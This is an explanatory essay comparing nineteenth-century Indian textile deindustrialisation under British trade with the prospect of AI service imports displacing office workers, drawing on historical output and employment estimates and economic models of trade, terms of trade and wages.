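# Colonial deindustrialisation as a model for AI service exports and job losses in trading partners

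## What the comparison claims

Deindustrialisation happens when workers move out of manufacturing. The best-known colonial case is India, where hand spinners and weavers lost most of their market to machine-made British cloth, mainly in the nineteenth century. Some economists and commentators now treat that history as a model for trade in AI services. A few countries, above all the United States, sell these services abroad, and the services increasingly do work that bookkeepers, programmers and call-centre staff are paid to do. On this view, office workers in the buying countries are in roughly the same position as the Indian weavers were.

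Many versions of the comparison concern India's information technology (IT) industry, which writes software and runs office processes for foreign companies. In a 2024 newspaper column, Andy Mukherjee compared that industry's prospects with the fate of Indian cotton. He wrote that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, when Indian spinners were reputed to be the world's most productive. By 1795 machines had cut the figure to 300 hours. Drawing on *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), he also described what happened to weavers. Machine spinning at first helped them, because cheap yarn meant more cloth to weave. Then the power loom took over weaving too, and the weavers had no other trade to go to. The classical economist David Ricardo, who had held that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, changed his mind.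 Mukherjee thinks Indian IT firms are "stuck on Ricardo 1.0" because they expect new jobs in prompting AI systems and finding local uses for them. He expects AI-equipped computers and phones, whose makers control access to the best digital assistants, to play the part of the power loom.

Mukherjee's column conflates Indian spinners, who were undercut from abroad, with British weavers, who lost their living to looms in their own country's factories. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), from the MIT Stone Center, makes clear in its summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's account that the weavers whose wages collapsed were British. If a trade can collapse in the country that owns the machines, the location of the machines may matter less than the comparison suggests.

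A year later Ajit Deshmukh, in *Is GenAI causing a Manchester moment for IT services?*, put more weight on ownership. Deshmukh, vice-chairman of the Indian financial group Equirus, wrote that the industry relies on labour arbitrage, selling Indian engineers' work to foreign companies that would pay far more for it at home. The big firms bill much of this work by time and materials, so a tool that saves hours puts revenue at risk. They also build on platforms that American companies own. Deshmukh put yearly revenue per employee at $50,000 to $60,000 for the large Indian firms, against $1.1 million at Microsoft and $1.9 million at Google, and argued that much of the value created in software flows overseas. The revenue figures are weak evidence for that, because a company that sells advertising or licences will have more revenue per employee than one that sells hours, wherever it is. He thinks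 Indian firms can still escape by building their own products.

### The steps of the argument

Neither writer spells out every step, but the full argument is a chain of five claims:

1. A new machine abroad makes the product much cheaper. In cotton this was the spinning machine and later the power loom. In office work it is an AI system that does a task for a fraction of a clerk's wage.
2. Imports rise as buyers switch. A rise fast enough to take the home market from local producers is import flooding.
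3. Local producers lose customers and cut jobs.
4. The people who held those jobs find only worse work.
5. The country loses the skills it would need to recover.

Cheaper machines lead fairly directly to rising imports and lost customers, provided buyers care about price and the cheap product is good enough. These effects alone don't amount to national harm. If bookkeepers who lose their jobs soon find equally good ones, the country gets cheaper bookkeeping and loses little. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what happens to the workers afterwards and on whether lost skills matter.

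The skills claim rests on the idea that people learn trades by practising them. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* gives the example of electronics assembly, where low-paid workers pick up precision manufacturing and their supervisors learn quality control. *Burning the Bridge*, by the economist Levy Yeyati (2026), formally models a version of this worry about AI. In the model, firms can hire AI agents from foreign suppliers. These are systems that carry out tasks of several steps, such as preparing accounts, with little supervision. Each firm is too small to affect the country's stock of trained people, so it ignores that stock when it decides, but many firms deciding this way can shrink it. Going back to human staff then costs more, and the foreign supplier can ask for a higher price when contracts come up for renewal. The supplier has less power to raise prices if buyers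 can move cheaply to a rival.

### Losing customers at home and losing them abroad

A country's workers can lose buyers in their own country to a foreign supplier (home-market loss), and they can lose foreign buyers (export-market loss). Indian cloth-makers suffered both. By the middle of the nineteenth century, India had lost all of its export market for textiles and much of its domestic one, according to *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson 2005).

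The American property company Opendoor provides a clear modern example of export-market loss. As Gupta (2026) recounts, it opened a development centre in India in June 2024, built largely around manual workflows. In June 2026 it laid off all 250 of its employees there, because AI had removed the need for the offshore work. Its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, wrote, "Our customers are in America, and that's where our operational work belongs." India's exports fell in this case, but its imports did not change, because nobody there bought an AI service.

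Most commentary on Indian IT is about losses of this kind, even when it uses the language of invasion. ThePrint's *Western AI agents are coming for India's IT jobs* is typical. The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) has a more cautious title but starts from the same concern, that the software development and payroll work foreigners send to India is among the work AI is best suited to take over. Under Development's *What can poor countries sell in the AI age* extends the worry to other poor countries, which have relied on manufacturing and service exports to grow. Import flooding, strictly speaking, happens in a country's home market, and a country can suffer badly from AI without it.

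The two losses also differ in who benefits. When an Indian company replaces Indian clerks with a foreign AI agent, part of the saving stays in India with the company or its customers. When an American company replaces Indian clerks, the saving goes to America, and India bears the loss without any of the saving.

Economists can express part of this difference through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. Suppose AI halves the world price of routine software work. A country that mainly sells such work must now deliver twice as much of it to pay for the same imported oil, so its terms of trade have worsened. A country that mainly buys it can buy more of it with each tonne of soya it exports, so its terms of trade have improved. Brazil is a net buyer of information and communication technology services, importing $13.33 billion in 2024 and exporting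 $6.17 billion, according to a Softex Observatory study reported in Comex do Brasil's *Déficit de US$ 7,16 bilhões no comércio de serviços de TIC* (2026). Some countries will pay less for agents but also earn less for what they export.

### How an AI service crosses a border

An AI service export is work done by an AI system that a firm in one country runs and a customer in another pays for. It is delivered over the internet, whereas British cloth came in bales through ports where officials could count and tax it. The customer may pay a subscription, usually a fixed monthly fee for each user. It may instead have its own software send requests to the supplier's model and pay according to volume. Or it may pay for each task an AI agent completes, such as reconciling a month's invoices.

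However the customer pays, this is trade, just as a foreign lawyer's advice is, because a resident of one country pays a resident of another for a service. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which sets the accounting rules for countries' dealings with the rest of the world, applies that principle to cloud computing, the rented computing power on which many AI services run. In an example in the IMF's *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, users in one country pay 100 to a company in another, and the users' country records 100 of imported computer services. Under Development points out that African firms that store their data on foreign servers are importing in this sense. Nigeria alone spends an estimated $850 million a year on foreign cloud services.

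The accounts change if the supplier sets up a local subsidiary. In another of the IMF's cases, users pay the same 100 to a subsidiary that runs data centres in their own country. Both parties are residents, so the country records no import. The external accounts show only the dividends that the subsidiary sends to its foreign parent, 40 in the IMF's illustration, and record them as investment income. A country could therefore shift much of its office work to foreign-owned AI with little change in its service imports.

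The rest of the money is also recorded under several headings. The IMF's guidance classes an automated business process as a computer service, but classes a similar offering as consulting if it consists mainly of advice. *Services Account*, a draft chapter of the IMF's manual, classifies call centres by the service they provide, so computer support and telephone selling fall under different headings. Trade statistics built on these categories have no separate line for AI. For Brazil, the closest regular figure is net spending abroad on telecommunications, computing and information services. Banco Central do Brasil's *Estatísticas do setor externo* (2026) reported $1.1 billion for May 2026, 42.5% more than a year earlier. The bank's next bulletin reported $0.7 billion for June, and Peduzzi (2026), in *Contas externas têm déficit de US$ 4 bilhões em outubro*, reported $0.8 billion for October.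 The figure is a poor guide to any trend because it covers much besides AI and fell by about a third between May and June.

### The bookkeepers of São Paulo

Levy Yeyati's model begins with an accounting firm that hands its work to a foreign AI agent while its customers stay local. In an invented example, a firm in São Paulo, before it makes this switch, receives 100 a month from its clients and pays 60 to bookkeepers and 40 to the partners. For simplicity, it buys no inputs. Its value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the cost of bought-in inputs, is therefore 100, and all of it becomes income in Brazil.

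Now the firm replaces the bookkeepers with an AI agent that produces the same accounts, from a supplier in California that charges 30. The firm has cut its costs by 30 and its output per employee has risen sharply, so the switch is a success by any ordinary business measure. But 30 now goes abroad, and the firm's value added has fallen to 70. If competition forces the partners to lower their fees, their clients get the gain instead, but the firm still pays 30 to California.

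Whether Brazil is better off depends on what the bookkeepers earn next. If they find new jobs that also pay 60, total income rises to 130, and the country gains everything the firm saved. If their new jobs pay 30, total income is back at 100, because the partners or the clients have gained what the bookkeepers have lost. Below 30 the country is poorer, and if the bookkeepers find no work, total income falls to 70. The break-even wage in this example is the price of the agent, so the supplier's pricing matters a great deal. The firm would still have switched at a price of 55, and the bookkeepers would then need new jobs paying 55, nearly as much as their old ones, for Brazil to break even.

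Brazil also has to obtain foreign currency to pay the supplier. The effect of using a foreign agent depends on whether the firm sells tradables, which can be exported, or local services, which residents buy. A São Paulo firm that keeps the books of São Paulo shops sells a local service, so paying for the agent adds to Brazil's import bill without bringing in dollars. A software exporter that hires the same agent might cut its prices, win foreign orders and use the proceeds to pay for the agent. Levy Yeyati therefore finds that local service firms need a larger cost saving than exporters do before a switch to foreign agents raises domestic value added, at least where wages can fall no further and some workers are already idle.

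### When workers leave an industry

Clingingsmith and Williamson call deindustrialisation strong if the number of manufacturing workers falls, and weak if only their share of total employment falls. If a country goes from 20 million manufacturing workers out of 100 million workers to 24 million out of 150 million, its deindustrialisation is weak, because the share has dropped from 20% to 16% while the number has risen. If the number had dropped to 15 million, the deindustrialisation would be strong. The same distinction applies to office work, where a falling share of jobs is much easier to find than a falling number, and much less alarming.

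Neither kind shows by itself that a country has become poorer. In Clingingsmith and Williamson's simplest model, a small country exports farm goods and imports manufactures. If trade becomes more open, its imports get cheaper and its exports fetch more, so workers move into farming and national income rises in the short run even as industry shrinks. If instead its own manufacturing becomes less productive, workers also leave industry, but wages and national income fall. Even in the first case, the country may grow more slowly for decades if industry generates investment and know-how that farming does not. Indian nationalists had something like this in mind when they wrote of skilled weavers forced back into farming.

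People who accept most of these definitions still fall into roughly three camps on AI. Some expect the whole chain to hold again, so that countries which buy AI from abroad lose good jobs and then the ability to regain them. Others answer that AI replaces workers wherever it is built, and that the bookkeepers would have lost their jobs just as surely to an agent built in São Paulo. A third camp holds that cheap imports leave the buying country better off on the whole, because its people pay less for what they need and most of those who lose a job can move to another.

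## What happened to India's cloth makers, 1700 to 1940

In 1700 India was the world's main producer of cotton cloth. Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* describes four regions that wove for distant buyers. Gujarat shipped mainly to the Red Sea ports, the Punjab sent cloth overland to Afghanistan, Persia and Central Asia, the Coromandel Coast in the south-east sold to south-east Asia, and Bengal supplied northern India. During the seventeenth century the English and Dutch East India Companies, which held their countries' monopolies of trade with Asia, began shipping large quantities to Europe. British manufacturers could not copy Indian methods because they needed a great deal of labour, and even in 1600 an unskilled English labourer cost nearly five times as much as an Indian one.

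India's famous cloth exports were a small part of what its weavers made. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, compares estimated exports of 50 million square yards a year, at their late-eighteenth-century peak, with a total output of 1,066 million square yards in 1820, which puts exports at a little under 5%. People in India wore the rest, so most of the industry's jobs depended on the home market, though losing export markets could ruin a town that relied on them.

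### The Calico Acts and the machines

Indian prints became fashionable in Britain, and the makers of woollens and linens, who were losing customers, lobbied for protection. Import duties from 1690 had little effect. The Calico Act of 1701 then banned printed calicoes (a plain cotton cloth) and some other Indian cottons. Merchants could still import white cloth and have it printed in Britain until another Act in 1721 banned that too, except for cloth they re-exported. The bans lasted, with amendments, until 1774, but India still sent Britain some 600,000 to 800,000 pieces of cloth a year for most of the first half of the eighteenth century. Some of this cloth was legally re-exported, but Broadberry and Gupta think traders largely got round the law.

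Lancashire mechanised spinning in the last third of the eighteenth century, and weaving mostly after 1820. The usual measure of the change in spinning, quoted by Mukherjee, is a fall from 50,000 hours to 300 for 100 pounds of cotton. The 50,000 hours can only apply to very fine yarn. Nagar collected 34 estimates of what hand spinners produced, nearly all of them Indian. On average, a woman who spent half her time preparing the cotton and half spinning it would have made about 37 pounds of yarn in a year of 250 eight-hour days, or roughly 5,400 hours for 100 pounds. One of the finer yarns in his tables would have taken nearly 34,000 hours for the same weight.

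Machines saved less labour on ordinary yarn than the famous figure suggests, though the saving was still huge. By 1900 a worker in an Indian spinning mill produced about 4,300 pounds of yarn a year by Nagar's totals, the same amount as 116 women using spinning wheels. The gap was narrower in weaving, where a mill weaver made about 19,000 square yards of cloth a year and a handloom worker about 400, a ratio of 47 to 1.

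India lost its foreign customers first. European manufacturers made muslin, the fine cloth for which Bengal was famous, from 1781. By the early 1790s Britain exported more cotton goods than it imported. Indian cloth exports to Britain fell sharply from the 1790s, while India's total cloth exports fell more slowly. Clingingsmith and Williamson report that Indian textiles made up about 38% of English merchants' trade with West Africa in the 1730s, 22% in the 1780s and 3% in the 1840s.

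### The home market after 1813

The Charter Act of 1813 ended the East India Company's monopoly of British trade with India, which allowed private merchants to ship Lancashire cloth and yarn to Indian ports. Sales took decades to build up, partly because moving goods inland was expensive before the railways. India became Britain's largest market for cloth by volume in 1839 and by value in 1843, according to *‘Deindustrialization’ Revisited* (Harnetty, 1991). Between 1885 and 1894 India took about 43% of Britain's cloth exports.

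The table gives Nagar's estimates of what happened to the Indian producers. Output is in millions of square yards, market shares are percentages of the value of cotton cloth sold in India, and workers are in millions.

| Year | Handloom output | Handloom share | Indian mill share | Import share | Hand weavers | Hand spinners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,066 | 97.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.65 | 4.35 |
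| 1840 | 1,027 | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 2.55 | 3.84 |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 56.2 | 0 | 43.8 | 2.57 | 4.54 |
| 1880 | 677 | 53.3 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 1.68 | 2.89 |
| 1900 | 1,144 | 58.1 | 8.8 | 33.2 | 2.84 | about 0.8 |
| 1920 | 1,284 | 49.2 | 28.2 | 22.6 | 2.43 | about 0.8 |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 6.8 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

Between 1820 and 1860, imports rose from almost nothing to 44% of the market. (The 2.4% for 1820 means little, since Nagar's own figures show that India was still a net exporter of cloth that year.) Handloom output hardly changed over those forty years, so the handlooms lost much of their market share before they lost much work. Indians were buying much more cloth, and British cloth supplied nearly all of the increase.

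Handloom output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880 but had recovered by 1900. After that, imported cloth lost market share, mostly to Indian mills, and by 1940 it had less than 7% of the market. India had begun to raise tariffs in the 1920s.

Handlooms' share of the market looks smaller when measured by quantity than by value. In 1880, measured by area, imports made up over 60% of the cloth Indians bought, but only 43% by value, because handloom cloth sold for more per yard on average. Value is the better guide to the income at stake, but official statistics rarely recorded handloom prices, so Nagar had to calculate them from a model of the industry. His total for handloom cloth in 1940 is 463 million rupees, close to a government committee's figure of 471 million.

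### From 25% of world industry to 2%

The most quoted statistic about Indian deindustrialisation is that India's share of world output across all industries, not just cloth, fell from about 25% in 1750 to about 2% in 1900. Clingingsmith and Williamson give these figures, drawing on estimates that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982. Bairoch estimated that India's share was 17.6% in 1830 and 2.8% in 1880.

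A country's share of world output can fall this far even if its own output doesn't fall. Suppose India made 25 units of goods in 1750, out of a world total of 100. If it still made 25 in 1900, when the world total had grown to 1,250, its share would be 2%. Indian production would have stagnated while Europe and North America built factories, but it would not have collapsed.

Bairoch thought that Indian industry had shrunk. His index of industrial output per head falls from 7 in 1750 to 3 in 1860 and 2 in 1913, while Britain's rises from 10 to 115. On those figures, India's total output would have stayed level only if its population had grown to three and a half times its size, and it grew by much less. But his estimates for early India rest on very thin evidence, and they are hard to reconcile with the figures for cloth, India's largest manufacture. The amount woven by handlooms and Indian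 mills together fell from 1,066 million square yards in 1820 to 801 million in 1880, then rose to 1,695 million in 1900.

Historians also disagree about when the industry declined. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, find a small drop in industrial output between about 1800 and 1830, enough to count as strong deindustrialisation on their definition. Nagar puts the main loss of jobs after 1860. Clingingsmith and Williamson, relying largely on prices, put most of the decline before 1860 and trace its beginnings to about 1750. By 1805–1810 a piece of cloth was worth less than a fifth as much grain as in the late 1760s, and because weavers had to buy food, cloth had become much less profitable to make. But the cloth prices for those years are London prices for imported muslins and calicoes. Most Indian weavers made coarser cloth for their neighbours, and its price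 may not have moved in the same way. Nagar also estimates that handlooms in Bengal used more yarn in the 1850s than in the eighteenth century, which is further evidence against an early collapse.

### Spinners and weavers

Commentators who compare office workers with Indian cloth-makers usually have the weaver in mind. Most of the people who lost work were spinners.

Spinning was mainly women's work, and many women did it at home for part of the day, in the afternoons in the districts of Bihar along the Ganges. A survey there around 1810 found that a woman earned about 3.25 rupees a year from spinning, while a male day labourer might make 8 rupees in 200 days. Machine-made yarn served the same purpose and cost far less. In Nimar, a district of central India, English yarn sold for a quarter of the price of local yarn in the late 1860s. Harnetty notes that buyers thought it weaker and dirtier,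 but it had replaced hand-spun yarn in everything except the finest cloth. In Chanda, a more remote district of the same province, it was only just coming into use. *Consumption of cotton cloth in India, 1795-1940* (Roy, 2011) dates the general decline of hand spinning from the 1870s, when railways reached further inland.

Nagar's count of hand spinners falls from 4.5 million in 1860 to about 0.8 million by 1900. He counts in full-time equivalents, so the number of women who lost some income must have been much higher. India's yarn production never fell, because Indian mills expanded faster than hand spinning shrank. By 1900 the mills were exporting over 40% of their output, much of it to China, where it put hand spinners out of work too.

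The importance of the spinners' loss is debatable. Nagar thinks it was minor for the country as a whole because the work was so badly paid. It was more serious for the women themselves. Many families forbade women to work outside the home, so spinning was one of the few ways they could earn money. Spinners gave up the work only after their earnings had fallen a long way, which Nagar takes as a sign that they had few alternatives.

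India had more hand weavers in 1900 than in 1820, although about 900,000 weavers, roughly a third, lost their work between 1860 and 1880. Cheap machine yarn lowered weavers' costs, and many of them made patterned or coloured cloth that power looms could not produce well.

The number of handloom weavers fell again between 1900 and 1940, by about 740,000, while their output rose by 70%. They had adopted the flying shuttle, an English device of 1733 that sends the thread across the loom much faster than a weaver can by hand. Each weaver made more cloth, but demand did not grow enough to keep them all employed. Histories of Indian deindustrialisation rarely mention this second decline, although it was nearly as large as the first.

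The weavers who stayed in the trade did not, on average, get poorer. Nagar gathered 593 reports of their earnings between 1800 and 1940 and calculated how much rice those earnings could buy, and the average shows no downward trend. But the earnings of a weaver who made the same plain cloth as the British mills would have fallen considerably between 1840 and 1880. Many such weavers left for other work, and the average excludes anyone who had stopped weaving.

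Even weavers who kept their looms could be very exposed to famine. The 1901 census of the Central Provinces, taken after the famines of the late 1890s, showed that the general population had fallen by 8.3%. Among the low weaving castes, the Koris had declined by 20%, the Pankas by 15% and the Gandas by 13%. The Koshtis, another weaving caste, had declined by only 3.7%.

### Dacca, Madras and the Punjab

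Most of the stories of ruin come from Dacca, now Dhaka in Bangladesh. In 1776, according to a report of the time, the city and its district had 8,400 looms weaving for buyers elsewhere, with 25,200 weavers and 80,000 spinners. The export trade held up until shortly before 1800 but had almost disappeared by 1820. The East India Company stopped buying there in 1817. In 1846, about 4,400 looms were still weaving fine cloth, roughly half the earlier number, but over 90% of their yarn was spun by machine abroad. Nagar estimates that about 74,000 of the 80,000 spinners had lost their work. Only the very finest muslins, which Indian princes and landlords ordered specially, still needed local hand-spun thread.

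The early decline was a disaster for Dacca but small on the scale of India. Handlooms in Bengal as a whole used slightly less yarn in the 1830s than at their eighteenth-century peak, then more until 1860. Yarn use fell steeply after 1861, and the fall was largely over by 1890.

In Madras, in the south, the number of handlooms held steady through the nineteenth century, though the population grew faster, and then rose after 1900. By 1942 Madras had more than twice as many looms as Bengal, measured in full-time equivalents, despite having a smaller population. Its hand spinners disappeared, as they did elsewhere.

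Even hand spinning survived in the Punjab. The province's handlooms used about 31 million pounds of yarn in 1861, 49 million in 1880 and 65 million in 1940. Its weavers made coarse cloth, much of it from hand-spun yarn, which tended to break when woven with a flying shuttle. That may be why only 5% of Punjabi looms had flying shuttles by the 1940s, compared with 67% in Bengal and 81% in Madras.

### Bihar and the trouble with early job counts

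Much of the early writing on the subject relied on impressions. In *Capital*, Karl Marx quoted a line that people still repeat: "The bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India." He attributed it to the Governor-General's report for 1834–35. The historian Morris D. Morris looked for the words in the report and in the Governor-General's papers but could not find them.

In 1976 the economist Amiya Bagchi made the first serious attempt to measure the loss of jobs. He compared the 1901 census with a survey of the Bihar districts along the Ganges that Francis Buchanan Hamilton had carried out for the East India Company between 1809 and 1813. As Clingingsmith and Williamson report his results, industry supported either 21.6% or 28.5% of the people at the time of the survey, depending on how many dependants each spinner had, and 8.5% by 1901.

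They prefer the lower starting figure. In that figure, spinners and their dependants were 10.3% of the population, weavers and theirs 2.3%, and everyone in other industries 9.0%. By 1901 spinning and weaving together supported 1.3%, and other industries 7.2%. Spinning therefore accounts for at least nine of the thirteen percentage points by which industry's share of the population fell. The decline Bagchi measured mostly reflects women who spun for part of the day, and its size depends heavily on how one counts them. Roy considers the mixing of part-time and full-time workers the most serious fault in employment data of this kind.

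Critics also argue that Buchanan Hamilton's survey overestimated both the population and the number of spinners per loom. Nagar adds that its figures imply south Bihar alone used about as much cotton as he would expect for all of Bihar. Clingingsmith and Williamson trust the survey more, and point out that it cost nearly $20 million in 2005 dollars. There is little doubt about the direction of change. South Bihar had 42,888 looms by Buchanan Hamilton's count and 21,598 in 1942, and Nagar, despite his doubts, accepts that Bihar probably saw a real decline.

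Later censuses have faults too. In the Central Provinces, census takers recorded a person's caste as his occupation, so a weaver's son who dug ditches still counted as a weaver. They counted 102,735 Koshtis, a weaving caste, in 1872 and 129,559 in 1881. The census commissioner concluded that weaving was not declining, although district officials were reporting that it was. Census tables can also exaggerate the decline. The economist Colin Clark published tables in which the share of Indian workers in manufacturing, mining and construction fell from 28.4% in 1881 to 12.4% in 1911. Daniel Thorner re-examined the same censuses and found that the tables were misleading and that the share had changed very little.

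Because of these problems, Roy started from the cotton crop. He multiplied the area under cotton by the yield, subtracted what India exported or used for other purposes, and allowed for waste in spinning and for trade in yarn. He then converted the remaining yarn into cloth. Each step needs an assumption, and the estimates for the early years depend heavily on these assumptions. Local officials' returns for 1860 gave 3.44 million acres of cotton. Roy thought this much too low and raised it to 5.04 million. He also assumed, mainly from a survey of one province, that the area had barely changed since 1840. That probably helps explain why handloom output is steady between 1840 and 1860 in the later version of his series that Nagar uses.

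Nagar estimated jobs by dividing output by what one worker could make, as he also does in *Indian deindustrialization revisited* (Nagar 2026). He deliberately assumed a low output per weaver so that nobody could accuse him of understating the job losses. Less cautious assumptions would reduce his estimate of the number of weavers before 1900 by about a quarter.

Nagar also revised the figure for 1900. Roy's own series, which Hai (2022) charts, puts handloom output that year at 646 million square yards, lower than in 1880. Because plague had cut yarn production in Bombay in 1900, Nagar used figures for 1901–02, changed the conversion from yarn to cloth to match the rest of the series, and arrived at 1,144 million. This puts output above its level before the decline began, whereas with Roy's figure, output was still falling at the end of the century.

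## The case that imported AI will repeat the harm

People who expect AI to repeat the harm argue that cheap imports can hurt a country even if many of its producers stay in business, so their case doesn't depend on a collapse in India's cloth output. They say that displaced workers end up in worse jobs, the money that used to pay them goes abroad, and the country loses a way of getting richer later. The argument is more than a century old, and its modern versions are mostly about poor countries losing their foreign customers.

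### Dutt, Naoroji and the drain

In *The Economic History of India Under Early British Rule* (1902), Romesh Chunder Dutt, a former official in the Indian administration, argued that millions of artisans had lost their earnings, leaving Indians in "helpless dependence on agriculture". He blamed policy first and machinery second. Prohibitive tariffs kept Indian silk and cotton goods out of England, while English goods entered India at little or no duty, so Indian artisans lost sales both abroad and at home. In his account, the power loom then completed the decline.

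Dadabhai Naoroji had already tried to measure India's poverty in *Poverty of India*, papers he read in Bombay in 1876. He took the land tax of about £21 million to be an eighth of what the land produced. Adding opium, salt and other items brought the total to at most £200 million, or less than 27 shillings a year for each of 150 million people. A generous allowance for manufacturing raised the figure to 40 shillings.

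Naoroji blamed what he called the drain. The 1991 Project (2024) reports that he thought Britain took as much as a quarter of India's yearly tax revenue, which left the country short of capital. In *The Benefits of British Rule, 1871*, he said Indians called the British system "the knife of sugar", smooth and sweet but still a knife. Dutt put the outflow at half of India's net revenues of £44 million. Taxes spent in London brought Indian weavers no customers. Dutt noted that the Mughal emperors had taxed heavily too, but had spent the money on Indian soldiers, builders and craftsmen.

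The same reasoning applies to bookkeepers in São Paulo. They spend their wages in local shops, but if their employers pay an AI supplier in California instead, that money does not reach those shops.

But a firm that pays for an AI agent gets its accounts done, whereas Indian taxpayers got little in return for much of the drain of wealth to Britain. Patel's *Dadabhai Naoroji believed the Indian civil service was the reason* explains that Naoroji tied the drain directly to the number of Britons governing India. He also counted business profits and interest on public debt as part of it, according to the Historical Association's *Adapted Tirthankar Roy interpretation*. An AI supplier's profits resemble those business profits, and in Levy Yeyati's model they can grow if customers find it hard to leave.

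Dutt's emphasis on policy also complicates the comparison, because American AI companies do not set Brazil's tariffs. The pessimists can reply that the Ottoman Empire also lost most of its cloth market, even though Britain did not rule it. Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, estimates that Ottoman producers lost 59 to 86 percentage points of their home market to imports during the nineteenth century, while Mexican producers lost only 15.

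The claim that ruined artisans crowded onto the land has less support. Williamson thinks industry probably employed 15 to 18% of Indian workers in 1800 and about 10% in 1900, and many of those who left had worked only part-time.

### A gain now and slower growth later

Williamson argues that cheap imports bring a country an early gain but may slow its growth for decades, if it loses the investment and skills that industry generates. In a hypothetical case, cheap imports raise income by 3% at once but cut yearly growth from 2% to 1.5%. The gain is gone after about six years, and after fifty years the country is 19% poorer than it would have been without the imports.

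Miller (2024), in *The virtuous spiral of Smithian growth*, uses an idea from Adam Smith to describe one way this could happen. When workers specialise, costs fall, which raises real incomes and widens the market, and a wider market lets workers specialise further. Between 1757 and 1947, Britain's income per head rose from $1,424 to $6,361, in 1990 international dollars, while India's rose only from $540 to $618.

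The worry with AI is that junior programmers and bookkeepers never become senior ones, or start firms of their own, because software does the junior work. This could happen whether a country loses its home market or its export market, but the evidence is more direct for exports. Under Development describes an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen small rug workshops in Egypt. Those that exported reported profits 16 to 26% higher and eventually made better rugs with the same looms and materials, because foreign customers demanded higher quality. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what a country learns from domestic work, such as bookkeeping for local shops.

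India's stagnation is also weak evidence for the growth argument, because so much else went wrong. Miller blames colonial control, including the East India Company's monopoly. Williamson argues that if cheap British cloth had been the main cause of India's deindustrialisation, India's terms of trade should have improved enormously, since the price of its main import was collapsing. They rose by only 15% between 1800 and 1870, compared with more than 230% in Latin America, the Middle East and South-East Asia, yet India lost at least as much industry as those regions. Williamson therefore gives a large role to the break-up of the Mughal Empire and to more frequent droughts, which raised the price of grain and so the wages that cloth-makers had to pay. Losing industry may still slow growth, but India's experience can't be used to estimate how much growth a country loses when imports are the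 cause.

### When the world needs less of what a country sells

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a new technology can make the world richer but a poor country poorer through the loss of its export markets. In their model, the poor country has only workers, who make simple goods. Rich countries buy these goods and combine them with capital to produce consumer goods. Capital includes machines and the training of skilled people.

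World output is K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour and a is the share of income that goes to capital. Labour gets the rest, so the wage is (1−a) times output per worker. Because the poor country exports only the product of its labour and imports consumer goods, the wage is also its terms of trade.

Korinek and Stiglitz give the algebra without numbers, so the figures in this example are invented. The world has 100 workers, 40 of them in the poor country, and 200 units of capital. Capital earns a third of all income. Then an invention lets capital take over some of the workers' tasks, and capital's share of income rises to half.

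| | Before | After the invention | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 200 | 200 | 567 |
| World output | 126 | 141 | 238 |
| Wage | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| Poor country's income | 34 | 28 | 48 |
| Everyone else's income | 92 | 113 | 190 |

World output rises by 12%, because firms can now use plentiful capital in place of scarce labour. But labour's share of that output falls from two-thirds to a half, so the wage falls by 16%, and the poor country's income falls with it. Rich countries could compensate the poor country in full and still be better off. A government could tax the winners to do this within a single country, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do it across borders.

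Not every country that buys and sells labour-intensive goods loses. With these numbers, a country gains if its people own more than about 0.93 units of capital per worker, a little under half the world average.

The most direct objection is in the last column of the table. The invention raises the return on capital from 0.21 to 0.35, so investors add capital until the return falls back to 0.21. The wage passes its old level once the capital stock has grown by about 41%, and by the time the return is back to 0.21, the wage is 42% higher than before the invention.

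Korinek and Stiglitz accept this result for a world with only capital and labour, as long as the return that investors require stays the same, but they doubt that the world is so simple. The gains may go to skilled workers, or to the owners of something scarce that production needs, such as land. A country that uses its export earnings to buy food may not be able to wait for the capital to arrive. Korinek and Stiglitz also allow that AI could raise demand for labour if it mostly helps people work instead of replacing them.

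Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that a few firms may supply everybody, because an AI system costs a great deal to develop but almost nothing to provide to one more customer. They expect the profits to collect in a handful of "superstar countries". This argument applies too when a country's own firms lose their home market. Importing countries would lose less if rival suppliers forced prices down.

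### The IMF model of robots and wages

Economic historians call the gap that opened between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century the Great Divergence. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could cause another. Alonso, Berg and colleagues had already modelled this possibility at the IMF in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020). Their model has two regions, one with 15 times the income per head of the other. Both use "robots", which include AI as well as machinery. Alonso and colleagues calculated the effects of doubling the productivity of robots in both regions.

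The outcome depends on how easily robots replace workers, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. If wages in a rich region are ten times those in a poor one, its firms use ten times as many robots per worker at an elasticity of 1, and a thousand times as many at an elasticity of 3. At the higher elasticity, the rich region has far more to gain when robots improve. In the simplest version of the model, with an elasticity of 3, its income eventually rises by 39%, and the poor region gains less.

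The poor region's income can also fall outright. When robots become more productive, savers in the poor region send their money to the rich one, where demand for investment is stronger. Investment at home drops, which lowers income until the capital stock recovers. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) reports a similar result for Asia, where poorer economies adopt AI later and face a higher cost of capital in the meantime.

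A permanent fall is possible if robots replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make become cheaper, so a region that specialises in them earns less for its exports. The damage again comes from losses in export markets, and the poor region could suffer it without importing any AI.

Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on their assumptions. At an elasticity of 1, the two regions gain equally. With only one kind of good, the poor region always ends up richer in the long run. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of goods made by unskilled workers would rise, and the poor region's terms of trade would improve.

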